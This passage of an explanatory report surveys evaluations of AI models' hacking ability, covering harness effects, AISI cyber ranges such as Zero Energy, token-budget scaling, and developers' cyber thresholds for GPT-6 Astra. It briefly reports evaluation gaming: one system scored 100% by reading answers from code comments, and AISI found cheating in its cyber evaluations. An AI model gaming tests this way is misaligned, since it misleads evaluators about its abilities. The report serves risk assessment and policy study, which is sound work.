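Finding all nine flaws is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software, because Riegler and colleagues had improved it over five versions against the same nine flaws. They also discovered that an earlier version had earned a false score of 100% by reading the answers from comments in the code. They rely instead on the difference between the two setups, which used the same model and the same program. But the experiment doesn't really show that a harness makes a small model good at finding flaws. The harness's pattern search and handcrafted inputs found seven of the nine, and the one finding credited to the model duplicated one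 that another component had already made.

AgentFlow is a much larger project that starts from more capable models. Liu, Shou and colleagues built it to design harnesses automatically (*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, 2026). AgentFlow represents a harness as a graph that specifies which agents exist, what instructions and tools each has, how they exchange information and what happens after a failure. It runs the harness, uses signals from the target program to identify which part caused a failure, and rewrites that part.

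Riegler and colleagues cite the project for a comparison in which one fixed model scored from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the harness. That range covers publicly ranked harnesses built by different people, so it doesn't mean that AgentFlow raised a model's score from 20% to 80%. The gap between good harnesses is much smaller. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.3% with AgentFlow, 81.4% with the runner-up and 65.6% with a harness called Terminus 2. Despite the leaderboard's title, the benchmark tests general command-line work, so these scores are only indirect evidence about hacking.

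AgentFlow's results on Google's Chrome browser are more relevant. Using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, it found ten zero-days, including two critical flaws that let an attacker escape the "sandbox" that is supposed to contain malicious web pages. Google confirmed all ten, so the result didn't come from tuning the system to known answers. The search ran for seven days on a cluster of 192 graphics processors. The results show what the model, harness and computing power could do together, but not how much each contributed.

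Other comparisons suggest that the choice between competent general-purpose harnesses mostly affects efficiency. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by no more than eight percentage points, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found a larger effect on success, with an OpenAI model scoring up to 29.9 points lower after moving from one harness to another. A bigger budget for each task closed that gap, because the model was slower in the weaker harness but could still finish given enough time.

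Models can still perform differently in the same harness. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared 24 model configurations in one harness for finding vulnerabilities. Depending on the configuration, 5.5% to 34.5% of the security findings were false reports. The ten models in Incalmo probably performed so similarly because Incalmo left less of the work to them.

### What can make up for what

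Everything an attack needs at each step must be supplied, but one component can often replace another in supplying it. For example, an attack requires knowledge of how to exploit the flaw, which can come from the model, a program in the harness or a person.

Information can replace some of the skill. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a harness that writes exploits for web applications and checks whether they work. When told where the vulnerability was, its agent could exploit 10 of 25 applications, up from 4. Attackers can sometimes find this location in a public description of the flaw. Knowing the location didn't help with the other 15 applications, and flaws that required logging in or several steps remained difficult.

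Specialised tools can do something similar. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested agents on commercial software whose source code was unavailable. General-purpose agents were nearly as good as specialised ones at finding flaws, but they struggled to prove the flaws were real by triggering them under a debugger. Giving them specialised MCP servers for examining and running the programs made them competitive at that too.

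Computing power is a more limited substitute. It allows more attempts, and if each attempt has an independent 19% chance of success, ten attempts give an 88% chance that at least one works, but extra attempts don't help if the chance is zero. Riegler and colleagues gave their small model a larger budget for queries, and even its best runs identified only four of the nine flaws. More analysis of the code never uncovered one flaw, which required reasoning about arithmetic across several files. Repeated attempts also require a way to tell success from failure. A crash detector can do this with little computation, but a model that invents findings can't do it for itself. A failed attempt on a monitored network may also alert the defenders.

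Human help is expensive, but a little can be very effective, particularly as a substitute for autonomy. The 32-step attack at 95% per step succeeds 19% of the time without help. If an operator checks the work after every eight steps and, when something has gone wrong, has the agent repeat those eight steps once, the chance of success rises to about 62%, again assuming that failures are independent. The operator looks at the work only four times and need not do any of it. GTG-1002's operators may have got a similar benefit from their few interventions.

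Tool access is harder to replace. A person can copy and paste commands instead, but that loses most of the advantage of automation. Adding more tools doesn't remove the need for judgement, as Caldera's failure showed.

A good harness can best substitute for a capable model when somebody already knows how to do the task. Incalmo's programs contained known exploits and standard techniques, and the small model's harness contained inputs designed for particular kinds of flaw. A modest model with a good harness may therefore be enough if Tarn's network has an unpatched, well-known vulnerability. But if the attacker needs a new zero-day, nobody can put the exploit into the harness beforehand, so the model has to contribute more. AgentFlow's search of Chrome shows that a sophisticated harness can still help, but that search used a great deal of computing power and a far more capable model than the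 one on the laptop.

Whether a model can carry out an attack therefore depends on its harness, tools, budget and human help. Sonnet 4 could attack either 3 or 37 of Singer and colleagues' 40 networks, depending on the harness. Few people have the expertise behind the higher figure, but it only has to be built into a harness once. Singer and colleagues published the code for their harness, Incalmo, so that defenders could use it, but attackers can download it too. Riegler and colleagues give similar reasons for calling restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient.

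## How fast the abilities have grown

Harness, budget and human help all affect what a model can do, so measuring how fast models improve requires keeping all three the same across models. Much of the best evidence comes from AISI, which has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests as the old ones became too easy.

### Capture-the-flag scores

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag puzzles into four levels of difficulty. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could do some apprentice-level tasks, which suit a person with less than a year's experience. In early 2024 models solved puzzles at this level just over 10% of the time, and by the end of 2025 AISI put the figure at 50%.

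Puzzles at the top level normally require ten or more years' experience. No model solved one before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's newly announced Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI allowed far more computing on these puzzles than on the easier levels, so the extra computing may explain some of the rise.

Scores like these can't rise much further. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 100% on ExploitBench, another cybersecurity test. High scores also need checking, because cheating can inflate them if testers miss it. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

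### Time horizons

A percentage depends heavily on which puzzles the testers picked. A time horizon is easier to interpret because it has a unit. AISI calculates its cyber time horizon from the time human experts take, much as METR does, but focuses on 80% reliability instead of 50%, which gives shorter horizons.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies to tasks that resemble the ones in AISI's suite, with the model allowed up to 2.5 million tokens on each. Tokens are the words and parts of words that models read and write, and testers count them to measure how much work a model has done.

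In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated every 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate (a factor of 2.8) or about an hour and a half at the faster rate (a factor of 5.9).

The February estimate doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter, because it covers models going back to late 2024, and a curve drawn through so few models can shift when one or two are added. Still, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out.

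Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. It is hard to say how much better, because AISI's suite had become too easy for them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did so with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

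### What a larger budget buys

The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable, but it hides much of what the newer ones can do. Until late 2025 the limit hardly mattered, because most models lost track of their work or got stuck long before they ran out of tokens. AISI and Irregular then gave models released up to November 2025 much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the newest could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual amount. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

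Each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million therefore helps about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, although the extra tokens cost 25 times as much. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run still cost only around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

An attacker would care most about the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. It is very high with a tiny budget because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. The hacker Fagerland watched attacking online shops paid about $50 per success.

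A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is longer than any task in the suite as AISI had described it in May, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

The budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A trend 60% steeper than doubling every 4.7 months would mean doubling about every three months. This conversion is rough because AISI calculated the 4.7-month figure from a longer period.

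The reason seems to be that long tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and testers record failures on tasks the agent might have completed with a higher limit. No model finished AISI's 20-hour corporate range with a limit below 30 million tokens.

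Extra tokens help more on some tasks than others. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, and hacking allows many such checks because the agent can see whether an exploit opened the system.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range, gives the agent access to the network at the start, so it does not test whether the agent could have broken in from outside. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

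The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, also in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to solve AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not released a new model in the meantime, so test results can go out of date even when a model's name stays the same.

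Cooling Tower imitates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment Claude looked for at the Monterrey water utility. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, yet AI models completed a 32-step range first, so one or two difficult steps can matter more than the number of steps. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack that equipment.

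*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the strongest closed models finished a 32-step, 20-hour attack exercise on a simulated corporate network in six or seven of every ten attempts. The leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps. One open-weight model had finished the exercise once in ten attempts.

AISI had only two ranges at this point, and a model might happen to suit one of them. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that builds ranges automatically by linking separate vulnerable machines. The researchers used it to make 1,148 ranges from 287 attack chains. In August, leading agents were much better at breaking into the first machines than at using each one to reach the next. AISI's results on its next range suggest that the best models have since become much better at moving from machine to machine.

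### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

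Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no planted route for attackers, and AISI knew of no other. The network had separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. It encrypted or signed its internal traffic, and administrators used a dedicated machine for sensitive work. The agent started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any account. Its task was to take control of the research section's Windows machines by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it no advice on how to do this.

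AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault interrupted a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that contrasting the five hours with the five months, as some news stories did, compares breaking into a network with building one. Nobody has reported how long human experts would need to break in.

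Twelve runs are still a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 80% would solve all twelve about 7% of the time. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is too large to be luck. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sol did well on an easier test, scoring 94% on simulated network attacks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Two models that both score near the maximum on one test can evidently differ greatly on a harder one.

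These results also depended on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its successful runs would have failed under a limit of 50 million. With a limit of 2.5 million, AISI would probably have seen no successes and might have concluded that the network was safe from current models.

AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models got in. On the earlier ranges, models had mostly applied known techniques. On Zero Energy, according to AISI's technical report, the Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges, and nobody can build this kind of skill into a harness in advance.

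### How far the result carries over to a real company

Zero Energy was easier for the agents than a real attack would be in many ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, and a member of the public could do less with the released version. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and AISI says its results support that rating.

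The agents also started closer to their goal than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected services inside the network without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, according to an AISI passage that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. For Tarn Valves, this would be like testing only the steps that follow once an attacker has got past the gateway. In the next version, AISI plans to test the stages before and after entry separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

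The machines also had automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or cut off the intruder. Sperisen and colleagues had already argued that such tests should include active defenders. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a good security team plenty of time to notice something, and *Sovereign by necessity?* reports the NCSC's view that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But if nobody at Tarn looks at alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning, a 15-hour attack could easily finish before anyone noticed it.

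AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well on simulated computers, including one that keeps login credentials away from an intruder who controls the machine. This has received less attention than the missing defenders, but it may matter a good deal because intruders rely heavily on stolen credentials. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was narrow and did not require the agents to steal anything in quantity, stay hidden or do any damage.

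The effect of the network's size and design is harder to judge. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services for at least some of their logins and security. It has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company. A larger, messier network takes longer to explore, but it also gives an attacker more ways in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

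Other conditions held the agents back. They had no internet access or human help, and AISI thinks a better harness or a bigger budget could have improved the results. It therefore described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' abilities on this network. But AISI did not test them against a company with a competent security team, so the findings do not establish a minimum for what they could do to one.

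Haigh's conclusion seems about right. He warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Tarn's network would probably be one of them, because Tarn is slow to install updates.

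In April 2026, the best model finished a weakly defended network with a planted route three times in ten. By December, two models had finished a much better protected network in every completed run. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from these ranges, because AISI cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

### A by-product of general progress?

According to The Decoder, AISI thinks this growth increasingly comes from general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy, without developers explicitly training models for cyberattacks.

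This is plausible because attacking software takes much the same work as building and repairing it. To exploit a flaw in Tarn's gateway, a model has to read code, work out how the code handles input its author did not expect, write a program that supplies such input, run it and correct it when it fails. A programmer repairing the gateway does nearly all of this. Keeping track of a 15-hour intrusion is also similar to keeping track of a 15-hour software project. A company that trains a model to be good at software development will therefore tend to make it better at attacks too, even if it does not intend to.

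The growth rates fit this account. AISI estimates that METR's time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The models that do best at hacking also tend to do best at other things. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed a hypothesis and designed an experiment to test it, which is a general research skill.

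None of this is conclusive. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, so the two trends are not fully independent. They would also rise together if developers were training their models more heavily on both programming and security. Outsiders generally can't see how much security material goes into a "general-purpose" model.

Some evidence suggests that hacking and programming abilities grow at different rates. Mythos Preview did far better than AISI's cyber trend predicted, but adding it to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. Its hacking may have improved more than its programming, although one model has little effect on a fitted curve. Skills within hacking also grow unevenly. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%.

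The strongest evidence against the by-product view would be a model that became much better at attacks through security training alone. OpenAI has built a similar model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has specialised security training and is offered to vetted users. In one test, OpenAI asked models to find new flaws in the current release of an open-source project and demonstrate the worst harm each flaw could do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol "due to its specialized training".

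The specialised model did worse on another test, which involved finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributed this partly to shorter output, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Sol can still refuse some requests that would help attackers as well as defenders, even for approved users, so the specialised model's lead on the first test might partly reflect fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

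Specialised training therefore seems to add to the gains from general progress. How much it adds is unclear, but on present evidence it adds less than a new generation of general models does. Testing GPT-5.6-Cyber on Zero Energy would help settle this. If it succeeded where Sol failed, security training would account for more of the growth than AISI's explanation allows.

An even better test would be to train two models the same way, except that one sees no security material. If that model programs as well as the other but can't get through Zero Energy, a developer could leave out offensive skill without losing programming ability. If it gets through anyway, a developer who wants to withhold the skill will have to give up a good deal of programming ability too.

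## What a capability threshold is and when it is crossed

Developers whose models improve this quickly have to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Several have tried to decide in advance by publishing capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they will add safeguards. It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold.

### Ability, risk and test scores

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-protected network without human help. A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm, so whether it is crossed also depends on who wants to attack, whether they can access the model and how good the defences are. Suppose a model can exploit the published flaw in Tarn's gateway. Installing the update greatly reduces the risk to Tarn without changing what the model can do.

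A test score is direct evidence of a model's ability but only indirect evidence of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet European and Californian rules, explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. Such tests are usually easier than real attacks. For example, a model that can't exploit a known flaw, even when given the fix for comparison, is unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one, but success at the first task doesn't show that it can do the second.

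Even a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than it seems, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A test also stops being useful for ruling out a capability once every new model passes it. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag puzzles and a benchmark of known flaws because models had become too good at them.

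OpenAI has put two very different sets of figures on the harm it wants to prevent. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Yet the highest cyber threshold has almost the same wording in both documents. Since the two damage figures differ more than a hundredfold, OpenAI is very unlikely to have calculated that wording from either one, and the link between the capability and the harm is a judgement.

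A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a similar procedure. When a model crosses a threshold, Google assesses the risk it would pose without safeguards, then the risk that remains with them, and releases the model if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

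### How the developers word their thresholds

A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold when it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A hardened target has added protections, so a single flaw is rarely enough to break in.

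A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-days of every severity, with no person involved, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

Google has a single cyber level. A model reaches it when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This is close to a risk threshold, because nobody can estimate expected harm from ability alone. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment.

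Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy to separate documents. One of these, its compliance framework, has tiers for cyber offence, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley. Even without a cyber threshold in its main policy, Anthropic has restricted models because of their hacking ability. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that the company kept one model from general release until safeguards were ready.

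The table below compares the thresholds. The wording for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon dates from 2025 and comes from the Berkeley study.

| Developer and level | Hardness of target | Human involvement | Attacker helped | Cost or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Reasonably hardened" | Automates whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | Not stated | Removes limits on scaling up |
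| OpenAI, Critical | "Hardened" | None, or only setting a goal | Not stated | "Many" systems |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Additional harm at "severe scale" |
| Anthropic, main policy | No cyber threshold | – | – | – |
| Meta | Fully patched, best-practice security | None | Not stated | Much cheaper than the black market, or quick |
| Microsoft, High | May include critical infrastructure | Model assists a person | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
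| Microsoft, Critical | Major flaws, or hardened targets | Model assists a person | Low skill, or well-resourced experts | Not stated |
| Amazon, Critical | New, high-value flaws | Automates building and using exploits | Moderate skill | Not stated |

A model can therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. If a model let a beginner find and exploit a major flaw in Tarn's gateway but failed against anything better protected, it would meet Microsoft's definition of Critical and fall short of OpenAI's. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording takes into account people like the Monterrey attacker, who knew little about industrial equipment but had Claude to recognise it. OpenAI's wording does not mention the attacker's skill.

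Few capability thresholds include numbers. Meta's threshold for zero-days refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Magic, a smaller developer, refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this criterion, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. The GTG-1002 campaign would have easily met it by Graham's estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of ten people.

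The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice starts from risk instead, and treats cyber offence as a systemic risk. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's summary of its duties under the code describes the risk that a model could enable large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, by making attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out or much more damaging. METR (2025) turned the code's chapter on safety and security into a template for developers, who identify each risk, analyse it and then determine whether it is acceptable.

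The developer still writes the thresholds. OpenAI has three tiers for cyber offence under the code. A model is in the first tier if it gives about as much help as public sources do, or assists with known methods of attack. The second tier closely resembles High, and the third repeats Critical almost word for word. OpenAI calls these "measurable thresholds", but none of the descriptions contains a number. So far, European regulation has given OpenAI's cyber thresholds a legal role but has not made them more precise.

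### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It tightened security around the model, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

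The Preparedness Framework is stricter about Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI announced only a partial pause. This is compatible with the framework, because OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical and may have specified the standards by the time it gave that rating. But outsiders cannot check when it specified them.

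OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and two days later the company began releasing the model with safeguards. Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and concerns Astra without those safeguards.

**Zero-days.** Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the best-known result but probably the least useful for this decision. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaws itself. OpenAI also thinks Astra may have seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead.

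OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39% on it, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had scored 100% on the older version, which suggests that version overstated its ability, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the new one appears to reflect a real improvement. During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in a working attack.

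OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research.

After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

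These are the strongest results for the first condition, although a strict reading might exclude them because a person had to notice the missing protections and ask for a second attempt. That person contributed no technical knowledge, and an attacker could have put the requirement in the original instructions.

**"Many" and "critical".** Irregular supplied most of the evidence on breadth. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real, current software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Among other things, Astra found a flaw that let it execute commands on servers running a widely used database system, and another that let a phone app change or delete text messages it had permission only to read. In a cloud database service, it found a way for someone without an account to read and alter data.

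| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which can happen because Irregular sorts challenges by how difficult it expects them to be. The Elite result is weaker evidence than it appears because there were only seven Elite challenges, and a model with a 25% chance of solving each would fail all seven about 13% of the time.

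Irregular also reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its browser test, Astra ran its own code inside the browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. OpenAI's experts saw Astra complete both steps, running code and escaping the sandbox, against the public version of a browser. Both findings can be true because OpenAI and Irregular used different targets and conditions, and may have defined "hardened" differently.

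The verdict depends on how one reads "hardened" and "many". If "hardened" means up-to-date, professionally maintained software with its normal protections, Astra had broken into several kinds of hardened system, and "many" is a fair description. If it means what Irregular calls fully hardened, the public evidence in September covered two products at most. OpenAI would then have been inferring that a model that can break browsers and operating systems, which are among the most heavily defended software in the world, can probably break much else.

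That inference seems reasonable, but "many" is ambiguous in another way too.

 

It is unclear whether OpenAI is counting products or machines. One flaw in a popular browser exposes every computer that runs it, so flaws in two products can expose a very large number of systems. The meaning of "critical" is also unclear. None of the successes that OpenAI and Irregular described involved industrial or military equipment, although OpenAI names both when it explains why the threshold matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a plain-language version of the threshold that refers to "many well-protected systems" and omits "critical".

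The second condition, carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal, had less support in September. On CyScenarioBench, Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 27% for Sol. These results are good evidence that Astra could sustain a long attack, but not that it could do so against a hardened target or with a new strategy. It was only about as good as Sol at evading detection. The best evidence for this condition came three months later, when Astra got through Zero Energy.

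On balance, the rating was justified. The browser and operating system results come close to meeting the first condition, and Astra's failures on fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests show that it had limits, but not that it was below the threshold. A careful assessor who took "many" literally could still have reached the opposite conclusion from the same tests. Critical is also the top level of OpenAI's scale, so Astra's successors cannot be rated higher. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating as GPT-6 Astra, even though it got through Zero Energy in about a third of the time.

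For Tarn, the argument over "hardened" hardly matters. A company that is slow to install updates was already in danger from models rated High.

### Thresholds without probabilities

Jackson and colleagues criticised this kind of wording in January 2026, arguing that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave too much room for interpretation. They also say that companies often fail to specify whether they are assessing the model alone or the model used by an expert. They object to treating a threshold as a strict line between safety and danger, because both the model's behaviour and the resulting harm are probabilistic.

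More broadly, they argue that thresholds rely too heavily on tests of ability and typically lack a specific threat model, an account of who might attack what, how, and with what result. Without one, a developer can't tell which abilities matter most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises its members to use detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

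OpenAI has partly answered this criticism. For Astra, it examined three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. In each, it considered whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need. But the published summary gives no probabilities, so outsiders can't see how the scenarios affected the decision.

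Another of the Berkeley criticisms now looks weaker. Jackson and colleagues thought companies paid too much attention to dramatic new threats that were then improbable, such as the complete takeover of a fully patched, well-protected network. The Zero Energy case came fairly close to that before the end of the year, although the network had no human defenders and lacked the latest updates. They were still right that ordinary attacks deserve attention, because the hacker who broke into more than 100 companies for about $50 each did not need a model that could defeat hardened systems.

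They also warn against judging each new model by comparison with existing ones, because a series of small increases can make a large risk look normal. Google's definition avoids this by using a world without generative AI as the baseline. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may still consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but if one plays a major role in a decision, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

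Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks as a remedy. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence others. Each quantity has probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, the probabilities change throughout the network.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model can break into networks like Tarn's. A capable model would pass a certain test 90% of the time, but an incapable one would also pass 20% of the time, perhaps because it remembers the answers. The model passes. The chance that it is capable is now

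(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%.

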